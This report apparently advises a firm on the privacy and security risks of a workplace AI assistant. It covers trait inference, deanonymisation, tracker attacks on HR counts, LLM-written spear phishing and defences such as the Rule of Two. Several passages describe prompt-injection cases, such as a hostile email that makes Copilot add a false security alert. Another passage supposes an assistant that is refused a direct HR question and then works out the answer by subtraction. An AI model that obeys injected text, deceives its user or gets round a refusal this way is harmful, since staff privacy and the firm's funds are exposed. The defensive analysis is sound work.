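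Gemini 2.0 Flash first described each advertisement, then summarised what the advertisements in one browsing session suggested about the viewer, and finally combined each person's session summaries. The researchers compared its guesses with two methods that used only national statistics. One always chose the most common answer, and the other chose at random in proportion to each answer's share of the population.

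| Trait | Model correct | Most common national answer | Random, in national proportions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 74.9% | 36.5% | 49.9% |
| Age, in seven bands | 41.2% | 20.8% | 14.9% |
| Party preference | 39.9% | 3.1% | 19.9% |
| Education | 44.9% | 21.8% | 26.6% |
| Employment status | 62.0% | 56.7% | 46.9% |
| Income, in twelve bands | 9.1% | 9.3% | 8.3% |

The model did no better than national statistics at predicting the exact income band, and only slightly better on employment. Its age estimates were off by less than one band on average.

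The national comparison makes some of the other results look stronger than they are. Always choosing the nationally more common gender was right for only 36.5% of the volunteers. Someone who knew this could have chosen the other gender every time and scored 63.5% without looking at any advertisements, about 11 points below the model. The volunteers' politics were also far from typical, since the most common national answer was right for only 3.1% of them. The study didn't test religion, disability, ethnicity or sexual orientation.

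The model's accuracy at inferring gender rose from 59.1% with a single session to 74.9% with all sessions combined. Bayes' rule predicts a gain as evidence accumulates, but this gain was much smaller than independent signals would give.

### Linking an anonymous account to a person

People often discuss an illness or their sexuality under a pseudonym, so an agent that identifies the writer also reveals the trait. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removed names, links and other direct identifiers, and asked an agent with web search to identify the person. The agent correctly identified 226 of them (67%), and 90% of the names it gave were correct. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

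These users had never tried to hide, so they were probably easier to find than people who have. The researchers also tested the agent on transcripts in which scientists described their work to an AI interviewer. Anthropic had published the transcripts after removing some identifying details. Of 33 scientists who had talked about past research, the agent appeared to identify 9 correctly and 2 wrongly, though the researchers could not check this with certainty.

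Another experiment shows that people become easier to identify as they reveal more. The researchers split the film discussions of 9,781 Reddit users into two profiles per person, then had a program match the profiles using only the films and opinions in them. They set the program so that 90% of its matches would be correct. It matched 3.1% of users who had mentioned one film in both profiles, and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more in both.

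Here too, false matches can outnumber true ones even at a low error rate if most of the accounts an attacker examines belong to nobody on the attacker's list. Lermen and colleagues estimate that their method could still find 9% of the matches, at 90% precision, if only one account in 10,000 had a match. This estimate is shaky because they tested about 5,000 accounts without a match, which is too few to establish the low error rate it requires. Among a million accounts, 100 would have a match and the method would find 9 of them, so 90% precision would allow only one false match among the other 999,900.

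The firm's "anonymous" staff survey could have the same problem. Suppose HR saves the comments in an all-staff folder, and one writer mentions her depression, a recent move from the finance team and a training course in Leeds. The assistant can read the survey and could also find the course's attendance list, which could help identify her. The firm should test whether the assistant can identify the writer of an invented comment before it relies on the survey's anonymity.

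### What people expect and accept

Asking an employee to check a draft for clues before she forwards it is a weak safeguard, because she may not foresee what a model can infer from it. In *Beyond PII*, Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025) showed 240 US adults short texts from which a model could infer one of eight attributes, such as age, occupation or relationship status. The participants did only slightly better than chance at judging which attributes a model could infer. After learning the answer, they tried to rewrite the text to prevent the inference, but succeeded in only 28% of cases. They paraphrased most often, which worked worst, while making the text vaguer or more ambiguous worked better.

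People object to only some inferences. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that shows people what a model could infer from their ChatGPT histories. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves. Comfort averaged 4.0 out of 5, and participants reported more curiosity than distress. But 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and comfort averaged 1.7 for the 23 inferences that participants found both intrusive and surprising. One participant described an inference about legal records and gender identity as a bit of a violation in the current political climate.

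Mistakes also bothered people. Participants rated 22 inferences as both inaccurate and uncomfortable, compared with 15 that were accurate and uncomfortable.

Comfort depended heavily on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 for the AI company improving its own answers, 2.58 for advertisers, and 2.34 for outside tools acting on the user's behalf. Monteiro and colleagues didn't ask about employers, but staff might well be less comfortable with an employer using the inference, because an employer can affect their pay and career. The sample was also small, fairly young and unusually familiar with AI.

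### Counts that single out one person

The HR tool returns only numbers, and the firm might reasonably add a rule limiting answers to groups of at least 10 people. A manager can get around this rule with a differencing attack, which means asking two questions and subtracting one answer from the other.

Suppose the purchasing team has 12 members, and the manager asks how many of them are on disability-related leave. The tool returns 3. The manager knows that only one member of the team joined the firm in May 2023, and so asks for the same count without people who joined that month. The remaining group of 11 is still large enough for the tool to answer, and it returns 2. The person left out must therefore be on disability-related leave. If the second count had been 3, the manager would have learned that she was not.

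Statisticians have long known about this problem. *Inference Controls for Statistical Databases* (Denning and Schlorer, 1983) gives the example of a department with one female professor. Anyone who knows the total salary of all its professors and the total for the men can subtract to find her salary.

The two questions can come from different people or on different days. Two managers can compare answers, or one manager can ask the same question before and after someone leaves the team, so that the second answer excludes that person. An agent makes the attack easier because a manager no longer needs to know the tool's filters. If the manager asks whether the colleague who joined in May 2023 is on disability leave, the assistant might try the direct question, be refused, and then work out the answer by subtraction on its own while trying to help.

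### The tracker attack

The firm could tighten the rule so that the tool also refuses to return any number below 10. This would hide the 3 and the 2. The tool would also have to refuse any number above 390, because subtracting such a number from the total of 400 gives the size of a small group.

Denning, Denning and Schwartz (1979), in *The Tracker*, showed that even this rule usually fails. An attacker can pad a small group with enough other people to make the question acceptable, then subtract them. The padding is called a tracker. Suppose the manager knows that the legal department has only one member who joined in 2021, and wants to know whether she has declared a disability:

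| Question to the HR tool | Answer |
|---|---|
| How many people work in legal? | 25 |
| How many people in legal did not join in 2021? | 24 |
| How many people in legal either did not join in 2021 or have declared a disability? | 25 |

The first two answers confirm that only one person in legal joined in 2021. The third group contains the same 24 people as the second, plus anyone in legal who joined in 2021 and has declared a disability. The third answer is 25 rather than 24, so the answers reveal that she has declared a disability, even though each number is well above 10.

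This tracker works for one person. Denning and colleagues also describe a general tracker, which works for everyone in the database. If the tool refuses numbers below *k* or above *n* − *k*, where *n* is the number of records, a general tracker is any description *T* that fits between 2*k* and *n* − 2*k* people. To find the size of a small group *C*, the attacker calculates

count(*C*) = count(*C* or *T*) + count(*C* or not *T*) − *n*.

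Everyone in the firm belongs to either *T* or "not *T*", so the two counts together include members of *C* twice and everyone else once. Subtracting *n* leaves the number in *C*. At the firm, *k* is 10, so *T* can be any description that fits between 20 and 380 people. Suppose *T* is "works at head office", which fits 150 people, including one of the three purchasing staff on disability leave. The two counts are then 152 and 251, and 152 + 251 − 400 = 3.

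The attack works for totals as well as counts. In an example with a 12-person university department, Denning and colleagues use three permitted totals to work out that one professor's salary is $15,000. They conclude that almost all databases have a general tracker and that finding one is usually easy. Raising *k* far enough to rule out trackers would also make most useful questions unanswerable.

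Trackers need a tool that accepts "or" and "not", so the firm can make the attack harder by limiting the assistant to a few fixed tables, such as headcount by department and grade. Denning and Schlorer studied 27 databases and found that about 1% of people were identifiable in tables that averaged 17 people per cell. With 400 staff, a table can have at most 23 cells and still average 17 people per cell. Four departments by five grades would fit, with 20 cells, but splitting that table by sex would give 40. The 1% is also an average, so the firm should still check for cells with one person in them.

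### Adding noise

A tool can also protect people by making its answers slightly wrong. Denning proposed answering each question from a random sample of the matching records, so that an attacker could not control exactly whose records were used. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and other computer scientists introduced in 2006, mathematically guarantees this kind of protection.

Take two versions of a database that differ only in one person's record. A tool is differentially private if, for any set of possible answers *S*,

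*P*(answer in *S*, first version) ≤ *e*^ε × *P*(answer in *S*, second version).

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. When ε is small, any answer is almost as likely whether or not the record shows a disability, so it reveals little about that person. For a count, the tool can achieve this by adding noise drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1/ε. At an ε of 0.5, the noise has a standard deviation of about 2.8. The manager who subtracts one noisy count from another gets an error with a standard deviation of 4, which hides a difference of one person.

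The guarantee also limits what the manager can learn by any other calculation. One answer can shift the odds that a particular person has the trait by a factor of at most *e*^0.5, or 1.65. In the purchasing team, 3 of 12 people are on disability leave, so a manager who knows only this would put the probability that any given person is on leave at 25%. One more answer could raise that probability to at most 35%.

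The protection weakens as the tool answers more questions, because the values of ε add up. Ten counts at 0.5 each have a total ε of 5, and *e*^5 is about 148. In the worst case, ten answers could raise the same manager's probability from 25% to 98%. Most sets of ten questions would reveal far less, but an attacker can choose questions that come closer to the limit. The firm therefore has to cap the total ε and make the tool stop giving fresh answers once the cap is reached. The cap has to apply to all staff together, or ten colleagues could ask one question each and pool the answers. An assistant that sends several queries to answer one request will reach the cap quickly.

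Noise also makes answers less accurate. An error of about 3 hardly matters in a count of 150, but it makes a count of 3 useless. Differential privacy limits only what a person's own record reveals. If an accurate count for a large department shows that almost everyone in it belongs to a union, a manager can guess that a particular employee there does too, whether or not her record was in the database.

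### How the law treats inferred traits

In the European Union, Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bars organisations from processing personal data "revealing" ethnic origin, political opinions, religious beliefs or trade union membership unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent or a duty under employment law. The same rule covers genetic data, some biometric data, and data about health, sex life and sexual orientation.

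The EU Court of Justice has held that sensitive data includes data that reveals a protected trait only indirectly. Case C-184/20, decided in August 2022, concerned a Lithuanian law under which an ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their spouses or partners. The court ruled that publishing these names was processing sensitive data, because a reader could infer an official's sexual orientation from them.

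Two later rulings address uncertain or incorrect inferences. In a July 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority (C-252/21), the court said that the prohibition applies whether or not the revealed information is correct, and whether or not the company was trying to obtain it. In October 2024, in *Lindenapotheke* (C-21/23), it held that orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy are health data, even though the customer might be buying for someone else. The court found a certain degree of probability sufficient but gave no figure, so it is unclear whether a guess with a 29% chance of being right would count.

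On this reading, almost any employee's mailbox contains sensitive data, and a firm in the EU needs an Article 9 exception for an assistant that might infer a trait from it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a further exception for sensitive data that remains in an AI system despite efforts to keep it out. A firm relying on this exception would need to check whether it has become law and in what form. British law has its own version of Article 9, but British courts don't have to follow these EU rulings because they all came after the UK's transition out of the EU ended in 2020.

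US anti-discrimination law mostly regulates what an employer does with an inference. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment decisions based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, but it doesn't generally prohibit a manager from guessing an employee's religion. The Americans with Disabilities Act goes somewhat further by limiting the medical questions an employer can ask employees and requiring the employer to keep the answers confidential.

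An employer that acts on a guess can be liable even if it never confirmed the guess. In 2015, the Supreme Court ruled against the clothing company Abercrombie & Fitch, which had rejected an applicant who wore a headscarf. She hadn't told the company that she wore it for religious reasons, but an assistant manager had guessed that she did. The court held that an applicant only has to show that the employer wanted to avoid accommodating her religion, not that it knew she would need an accommodation. Disability law also protects many people whom an employer wrongly believes to be disabled.

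Some state privacy laws regulate the inference itself. California's, for example, treats as personal information any inferences a business draws to profile someone, and it covers employees of larger businesses. Elsewhere in the US, a manager who asks the staff assistant which team members might be pregnant may not break any law by reading the answer. But if the manager later denies one of them a promotion, the assistant's log of that question could be evidence in her discrimination claim.

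## Estimate how much read access helps targeted phishing

Targeted phishing, also called spear phishing, relies on details about the recipient, some of which are publicly available online. The firm therefore needs to estimate how much more convincing a message becomes when its writer also knows what the staff assistant can read.

### What the assistant's sources add to a message

The purchasing employee's mailbox shows who works with whom, including who approves her payments and which people she deals with at the supplier. It also shows current business, such as an order whose invoice she expects this week. A language model can copy her manager's tone from the manager's emails, including the usual greeting, sentence length and sign-off. The calendar shows when her manager will be on a flight, which is when a request for an urgent payment is hardest to check.

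How a fraudster can use these facts depends on how the facts leaked. An intruder who has taken over an employee's account can send messages from it, while someone who has only the leaked data must write from an outside account. An attacker who plants instructions in a source the assistant reads may not need to write to anyone else, because the assistant's answer can contain the deception.

### An intruder who questions the assistant

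Barracuda's *AI-enabled email accounts could become the ultimate insider threat* (2026) describes an attack that starts from one compromised Microsoft 365 account. The intruders use the account's Copilot to learn the organisation's structure and choose the chief executive as their next target. They have Copilot draft a message in the account owner's style, based on an existing email exchange between the owner and the chief executive. The chief executive trusts the sender and clicks a link that supposedly leads to an invoice.

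Barracuda sells email security, and its article includes screenshots of the attackers' prompts, which a real victim would rarely have. The attack was therefore probably staged. Michael Bargury, a security researcher, had already demonstrated the idea on Copilot in 2024.

Copilot only read and drafted in this attack, so a read-only assistant could have helped just as much. The intruders could send the message themselves from the mailbox they had taken over.

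Varonis' *Your AI Assistant Is an Attacker's Favorite Recon Tool* (2026) argues that an assistant mainly saves an intruder time. Without one, the intruder browses folders and searches the mailbox for words such as "wire transfer", and each opened file leaves a record. With one, the intruder can ask a single question and get a summary drawn from many files. The assistant's queries may still appear in a log, but monitoring rules that look for unusual file access can miss them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Penetration Test Asks Questions About Copilot Access to SharePoint Online* (2025) adds that files read through Copilot don't appear in the list of files last accessed. Varonis sells software for reducing excess permissions, and its article doesn't report a real incident.

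### Stolen facts used later

Data that has left the firm through one of the assistant's outlets can help a fraudster for a long time. Resetting the employee's password shuts out an intruder but doesn't retrieve what the intruder has already copied. A leaked price ceiling may be out of date within months, but the names of a supplier and the person who approves its invoices may stay accurate for years.

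FIR Risk's *Same AI, Different Mission* summarises a case that Google's threat researchers observed. A group that Google calls UNC6418 used Google's Gemini model to gather account credentials and email addresses. Soon afterwards, the group sent phishing messages to those accounts in a campaign focused on Ukraine and the defence sector.

Microsoft describes another real campaign, in which the attackers sent messages from an organisation they had probably already compromised. The messages imitated the usual notice that someone has shared a SharePoint document, and the link required the recipient to log in, as a real one might.

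In both cases, attackers collected information first and used it in a later campaign. A firm should expect the same if its own data leaks, although neither case involved data that a workplace assistant had leaked.

### An assistant that deceives its own user

In *CO-PILOT, DISENGAGE AUTOPHISH*, the security company Permiso tested whether a hostile email could make Copilot mislead the user. Researchers added instructions to the end of a routine-looking email and asked Copilot to summarise it. In some cases, the summary ended with a false security alert and a link.

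The result depended on where the user asked for the summary. Outlook's summary button sometimes detected the attack, and the Copilot panel beside the message was usually more cautious. Copilot in Teams, Microsoft's chat program, followed the instructions most readily. In some tests it also looked up recent Teams messages and put information from them into the link. Permiso reported the flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft finished fixing it on 11 March.

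*Researchers Uncover New Phishing Risk Hidden Inside Microsoft Copilot* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Andi Ahmeti, who found the risk, said the most interesting result was how much more convincing the text became inside the assistant's window. This is plausible, since people have learned to distrust emails but not summaries. However, Permiso didn't measure how many users would click.

Blocking every way the staff assistant can send data out of the firm would not stop this kind of attack, because the attack doesn't require any data to leave. A fraudster could send the purchasing employee an email that instructs the assistant to tell her that her supplier has changed its bank account. The assistant might add the correct order number from her mailbox, even though the fraudster never learns that number. Removing links from the assistant's answers wouldn't be enough either, since she could copy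 the false account number by hand.

### How many more people click on a personal message

None of these cases shows how often a targeted message succeeds. The best evidence comes from a field experiment at the Technical University of Braunschweig in Germany. Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, included 7,741 staff in simulated phishing as part of the university's security training. For 4,010 of them, a web search for their email address found public information. Software then wrote a personal message as follows:

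1. It downloaded the first five pages in the search results.
2. One language model extracted the information about the recipient, and another turned it into a profile.
3. A third model chose the most suitable of 12 invented senders.
4. A version of that model, fine-tuned on invented examples, wrote the message.

A security researcher also wrote 100 personal messages by hand, spending five minutes on research and two on writing for each. The other staff received one of two generic messages.

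| Message | Sent | Delivered | Clicks | Reported click rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic, written by a person | 2,166 | 1,918 | 79 | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by a model | 2,165 | 1,735 | 65 | 3.7% |
| Personal, written by models | 3,310 | 3,177 | 330 | 10.0% |
| Personal, written by a person | 100 | 99 | 24 | 24.2% |

The two generic messages had a combined click rate of 3.9%. The automated messages cost about $0.03 each, or roughly $120 for all 4,010 that the software generated. Most of that went to renting a graphics processor for 50 hours.

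Published accounts differ on how much personalisation raises the click rate. The January preprint gives a ratio of 2.74, which matches the rate for all personal messages, including those written by hand, divided by the rate for all generic ones (10.8 / 3.9). BIFOLD's *AI Goes Phishing*, an August summary from the researchers' institute, gives 2.4, which matches the rate for automated personal messages divided by the rate for the generic message written by a person (10.0 / 4.1). In the conference abstract, Czybik and colleagues say that personalisation "almost triples" the click rate.

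All of these comparisons probably overstate the benefit, because the groups contained different people. Everyone who received a personal message had public information online, but most people who received a generic one did not. The researchers also sent generic messages to 600 randomly chosen people who had public information. Of the 547 messages that arrived, 32 (5.9%) got a click, compared with a rate of 3.6% among people without public information.

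The 10.0% also needs correcting to 10.4%, because it is clicks per message sent, while the other rates in the table are per message delivered. Automated personalisation therefore raised the click rate by a factor of about 1.8 among comparable people. With only 32 clicks in the comparison group, the true factor could plausibly be from 1.25 to 2.5.

### More information did not mean more clicks

Czybik and colleagues divided the recipients of automated messages into three groups by profile length. People with short profiles clicked 12.7% of the time, those with medium profiles 12.1%, and those with long profiles only 6.3%. People with long profiles clicked on generic messages 5.5% of the time, so personalisation barely raised their click rate.

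The researchers suggest that the models paraphrased long profiles and left out the telling details. But the messages for all three groups reused a similar share of words from the profiles (medians of 17% to 18%), a difference that seems too small to explain why clicks halved. People with long profiles may also receive many real conference invitations and have learned to ignore them. Either way, a fraudster who steals a whole mailbox won't necessarily write a better message than one who knows three relevant facts.

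Skill in using the facts mattered a great deal. The person who wrote by hand had the same kind of public information as the models, but their messages got more than twice the click rate. The hand-written result comes from one author and 99 delivered messages, so the true rate could be from about 17% to 34%. The models were small enough to run on one graphics processor, and today's best models would probably close some of the gap.

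### Why another experiment found 54%

In *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026) compared generic and personalized phishing messages in a study of 101 participants. The click rate was 12% for generic messages and 54% for personalized messages, whether they came from human experts or a fully automated system. When a person helped the system, the rate was 56%.

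The participants were volunteers, recruited mainly around universities, who received a $5 gift card or donation. They gave their affiliation and field of work when they signed up, which made it easy for the system to find the right person. The researchers also told them to expect "targeted marketing emails", so a relevant message from a stranger was no surprise. In Braunschweig, by contrast, staff were warned about simulated phishing a week before the messages began and told to delete anything suspicious.

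Better models probably contributed too. Heiding and colleagues used GPT-4o for research and mainly Claude 3.5 Sonnet for writing, and the resulting profiles were accurate in 88% of cases. This may be why automated messages did as well as the human experts' messages here but not in Braunschweig. But each group had only about 25 people, so one click changed the group's click rate by 4 percentage points, and the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between the automated and expert messages.

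For a firm that trains its staff, the Braunschweig rates are the better starting point. The 54% rate shows what can happen when people are expecting a message.

### Which workplace details convince people

In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) studied phishing that uses details an outsider would often struggle to find. They asked 180 working adults in the US for information about their jobs, including the first name of a coworker and a project they shared. GPT-4o then wrote eight phishing messages for each person, two at each of four levels of detail. The participants knew the messages were simulated phishing. They rated how convincing each one was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the message or report it.

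| What the model knew | Convincingness, out of 100 | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the messages with all the details had a clearly higher rate of intended clicks than those that named just the workplace. Of the messages with all the details, 300 came from a named person who mentioned the coworker, and participants intended to click the link in 47.3% of them. The published totals imply a rate of about 21% for the other 58. This suggests that mentioning a coworker accounted for most of the increase, but GPT-4o decided which messages would mention one, so the two sets may have differed in other ways.

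Participants found messages less convincing when they mentioned a task the participant never did or a team that didn't exist. Of 62 comments about the channel, 58 were negative, often because the participant would have expected a call or chat message instead of an email. An attacker who could question the staff assistant would avoid many of these mistakes, since the mailbox shows which teams exist and how colleagues usually ask for things.

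Personal details also made people less likely to report a message. Participants said they would report about 25% of the least detailed messages but only 16% of the most detailed ones. If employees behave the same way in practice, the firm will learn about a targeted attack later than about a generic one.

These percentages reflect what people said in a survey they would do, so they are not comparable with real click rates. Francia and colleagues chose a survey because a field test would have required sending highly personal deceptive messages to real workplaces.

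### Phishing from an internal address

Lateral phishing is phishing that comes from a compromised account inside the organisation. *Lateral Phishing with Large Language Models* (Bethany, Galiopoulos and colleagues, 2024) simulated it on 9,129 employees of a US university, using messages written by GPT-4 and by a communications professional. The table combines the results for GPT-4 and the professional, which were similar for most messages.

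| Apparent sender | Clicked | Entered data on the linked page |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient's supervisor | 21.5% | 10.9% |
| The university's events office | 8.4% | 3.3% |
| An unfamiliar colleague | 4.7% | 1.1% |

The supervisor's name seems to have made a large difference, but the messages also had different subjects. The supervisor's message asked about professional development, while the unfamiliar colleague's offered a job, which staff may have found suspicious from anyone. An internal address wasn't enough by itself to make a message more effective, because the job offer did about as well as generic outside mail in Braunschweig.

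Of the 463 people who entered data, 34 answered a questionnaire. On average, they rated the internal address's influence on their trust at 4.77 out of 5. Some had discussed professional development with their supervisor earlier that day. The timing was a coincidence, but a fraudster who could read calendars could arrange it.

This is the closest of the field experiments to an attack from inside, but it didn't use private information. The most useful fact in the experiment was who supervises whom, which the university publishes. A firm of 400 people may not publish this, in which case a fraudster could get it from the staff assistant.

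*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) cites an older study with an even larger effect, in which information from people's social networks raised phishing success from 16% to 72%. Knowing who someone's contacts are may therefore help an attacker more than knowing their job title.

### The estimate for ten employees

Suppose a fraudster targets ten employees who can approve payments, and each decides independently whether to click. The formula for the chance of at least one leak over many messages also gives the chance of at least one click. At a click rate of 3.9%, that chance is 1 − 0.961^10, or 33%. At 10.0%, it is 65%. The table applies the same formula to the other results:

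| Message | Rate per person | Chance of at least one in ten |
|---|---|---|
| Generic, all recipients in Braunschweig | 3.9% | 33% |
| Generic, people with public information | 5.9% | 45% |
| Personal, written by models | 10.0% | 65% |
| Personal, written by a person | 24.2% | 94% |
| From a supervisor's address, clicks | 21.5% | 91% |
| From a supervisor's address, data entered | 10.9% | 68% |

For people who are easy to find online, the fairer comparison is 45% versus 65%. A fraudster could also reach a 65% chance of at least one click by sending about 27 generic messages at the 3.9% rate. If a click from any employee is enough, the fraudster can send generic mail to all 400 and will almost certainly get one. Personal details matter most when only a few people can do what the fraudster wants, such as change a supplier's bank details.

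The ten decisions may not be independent. If the first recipient recognises the message and warns the others, the real chance is lower than the formula gives.

A click also doesn't always lead to a compromise. In the lateral phishing experiment, 44% of people who clicked then entered data, and a second login check might have stopped an attacker from using a stolen password. A filter may block the message before anyone sees it, though filters vary widely in effectiveness. In a test, Braunschweig university's commercial filter flagged only one of 3,949 messages. Heiding and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet classified 381 emails with 97.25% accuracy and no false alarms.

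### Whether attackers need the assistant

Criminals carried out targeted phishing long before firms had AI assistants, so restricting the staff assistant might achieve little. Microsoft (2026) reports that a group it calls Storm-2949 used compromised accounts to search victims' OneDrive and SharePoint files for documents about remote access, and then copied files on a large scale. A search like this doesn't require an assistant. Bethany and colleagues describe an incident at their own university in which attackers compromised seven accounts, targeted senior staff and tried to divert payments overseas, and which took more than 2,000 hours of work to respond to.

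Public information may also be enough. Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues found that 10 to 15 Instagram posts gave a model most of what it could use, and that the finished messages typically contained only one or two facts specific to the target.

Bethany and colleagues cite a study of 113 million emails at 92 organisations, which found that most lateral phishing was generic even though the attackers had access to a real mailbox. Generic messages may work well enough, or attackers may have found that reading a stranger's mail took too long, a task that an assistant can do quickly.

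The objection that attackers can already do this is strongest when an intruder already controls an account, since the assistant gives that person speed rather than new access. It is weaker for an outsider who gets data through prompt injection, because without the assistant that person might never have seen the price ceiling or learned who approves invoices. It doesn't apply when the assistant deceives its own user, because that attack depends on the assistant.

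### What internal data adds

None of these experiments compared real clicks on otherwise identical messages using public and internal facts, so the firm can make only a rough estimate. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, adding a coworker and a shared project raised intended clicks from 36.3% to 43.0%, a factor of about 1.2. If the same factor applied to the 10.0% click rate in Braunschweig, the rate would rise to about 12%, and the chance of at least one click among ten people would rise from 65% to 72%.

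That estimate may be too low, because the survey didn't test real timing or a familiar writing style. The hand-written messages in Braunschweig reached 24.2% using only public facts, and a capable model with access to a mailbox might do at least as well. A range of 12% to 24% per person seems reasonable for planning, which gives a 72% to 94% chance of at least one success among ten people. However, this range depends on a factor taken from one survey and on the results of one skilled author.

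The firm could measure the effect by adding a comparison to its phishing training. It would randomly divide the staff in half and send everyone the same request from the same outside address. One half would get a version that uses only public facts, and the other half would get one that adds a harmless internal fact, such as a project name. As in Braunschweig, staff representatives should approve the test, and the firm should record only totals so that nobody gets into trouble for clicking.

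With 200 people in each half, the test would have about an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 20%. Detecting a rise from 10% to 15% with the same reliability would require nearly 700 people in each half, so a firm of 400 could miss a smaller effect that still matters.

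## Choose restrictions and know what each one costs

Every restriction on the staff assistant prevents some useful work along with some harm. The firm should begin with restrictions that keep data out of the model's context, because the model can't leak data it never receives. Next, the firm should close the outlets through which data could leave, though this works only for the outlets it has found. Measures that rely on the model to resist an attack should come last because they sometimes fail.

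### Remove sources and fields

The simplest restriction is to disconnect a source or hide a field that few tasks need. The GDPR's data minimisation principle requires organisations to limit personal data to what is necessary for their purpose. Security engineers have a similar principle, least authority, which *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents* (Adam, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes as giving each tool only the permissions it needs to do what the user wants.

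The firm can estimate how many requests a restriction would cause to fail by checking a sample of the assistant's past requests. Suppose 190 of 200 calendar requests needed only the times of appointments, and 10 also needed titles, places, guests or notes. If the calendar tool returned only times, those 10 requests would fail. The hotel request would be one of them, because the assistant learned the supplier's name from the title of Tuesday's appointment. The employee in purchasing would have to type the supplier's name herself, but the assistant would no longer see "Friday prayers" or the name of a clinic.

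Some clues would remain. The calendar would still show an hour blocked out every Friday, and that alone multiplied the odds of a trait by 20 in the earlier example.

The mail tool could similarly return only the paragraph that matches a search. It would then give the assistant the supplier's address without the price ceiling, if the manager had put them in different paragraphs. But the assistant might miss a later message saying that the supplier has moved.

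A filter can also remove certain kinds of data from every result. This works well for bank account numbers, which have a fixed format, but the results from Huang and colleagues suggest that it would do little to hide someone's health or religion.

### Use the asker's own permissions

Each tool should log in as the employee who is asking, so that a receptionist can't get answers from the finance director's files. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised, and tells security teams to verify who an agent is acting for.

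Limiting an assistant to files the asker can open is harder when it searches a prepared index instead of the files themselves. The program that builds the index usually needs access to everything, so the search tool has to check the asker's permissions again for each result. If it relies on permissions copied when the index was built, an employee who has since left a project can still search that project's files. In a group chat, everyone sees the answer, so the assistant should use only files that all the participants can open.

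An agent that uses the asker's permissions can still read a salary spreadsheet that someone shared with all staff. An attacker can also still use a hostile email to misuse the employee's own access, as the user of Hardy's compiler misused the compiler's access. The main drawback is that each job with no asker, such as an overnight report, needs its own account with narrow permissions.

### Return answers in place of records

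A tool can do a calculation on its own server and return only the result. For example, a bank-details tool could compare the account number on an invoice with the one in the purchasing system and return "match" or "no match", so the stored number would never enter the agent's context. The employee could also use this tool to check a message claiming that her supplier has changed banks.

A yes-or-no answer reveals at most one bit, but repeated calls can reveal much more. Suppose an assistant can use a tool to check whether a quote is below the firm's price ceiling. A ceiling under £100 has 10,000 possible values to the penny. An attacker who controls the assistant can halve the range with each call and find the exact ceiling in at most 14 calls, because 2¹⁴ is 16,384. If the tool accepts only three quotes per order, the same method leaves about 1,250 possible values.

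The HR tool already returns counts instead of records. For the same reason, the firm should restrict it to a few fixed tables and add noise to the counts through differential privacy.

Computed answers take more development work, since somebody has to write and maintain a function for each kind of question. The assistant also can't answer questions that nobody foresaw. If the employee asks why a supplier raised its prices last spring, she needs the supplier's letters, which a yes-or-no tool can't replace.

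### The Rule of Two

After these steps, the employee's mailbox still contains both private data and text from outsiders. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) gives a rule for designing agents that have to work with such sources. It lists three properties:

- **A:** the agent can process untrustworthy inputs.
- **B:** the agent can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** the agent can change state or communicate externally.

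Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session. A new session starts with an empty context. If a task requires all three properties, the agent needs supervision, such as a person who approves its actions.

The rule builds on Willison's three conditions, but property C also covers changing data. Read-only access therefore removes only half of C:

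| Version of the staff assistant | A: untrustworthy inputs | B: private data | C: changes state or communicates externally | Satisfies the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six reading tools plus a tool for sending email | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| All six reading tools | Yes | Yes | Yes, through web search and web fetch | No |
| No web tools, but answers can load outside images | Yes, through email | Yes | Yes, through the employee's browser | No |
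| No web tools, and no outside images or live links in answers | Yes, through email | Yes | No | Yes |
| Web tools only | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The second row shows the assistant as the firm first set it up. Someone who equated property C with write access would have approved that setup.

Human approval is a weak way to satisfy the rule if people have to give it often. If 400 employees each make five requests a day and each request needs three web calls, they will see 6,000 approval prompts a day in total. Adam and colleagues note that permission prompts cause alert fatigue and rely on the user understanding what the action will do. Meta also mentions the risk of a user blindly confirming a warning.

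### Split the job between sessions

The last two rows of the table suggest splitting the assistant into two sessions. One reads mail, files and the calendar but cannot contact the outside, while the other uses the web but has no access to private data.

For the hotel request, the employee first asks the private session for the supplier's address, then copies it into the web session and asks for hotels nearby. A hostile hotel page can still give the web session instructions, but the address is the only thing there to steal. The private session can still be tricked by a hostile email into reading the price ceiling, but it can't send the price anywhere.

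The copied text is the weak point. A hostile email could instruct the private session to write the address as "1420 Ceiling Street", which would carry the price into the web session. The employee might notice, but a program that checks the address against the purchasing system would be more reliable and could also pass the address along automatically.

Meta also describes a session that changes its properties partway through. The agent starts on the web without private data, then permanently loses its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. This suits a task such as reading about a new customs rule and then checking which of the firm's contracts it affects, but not the hotel request, which needs private data before the web.

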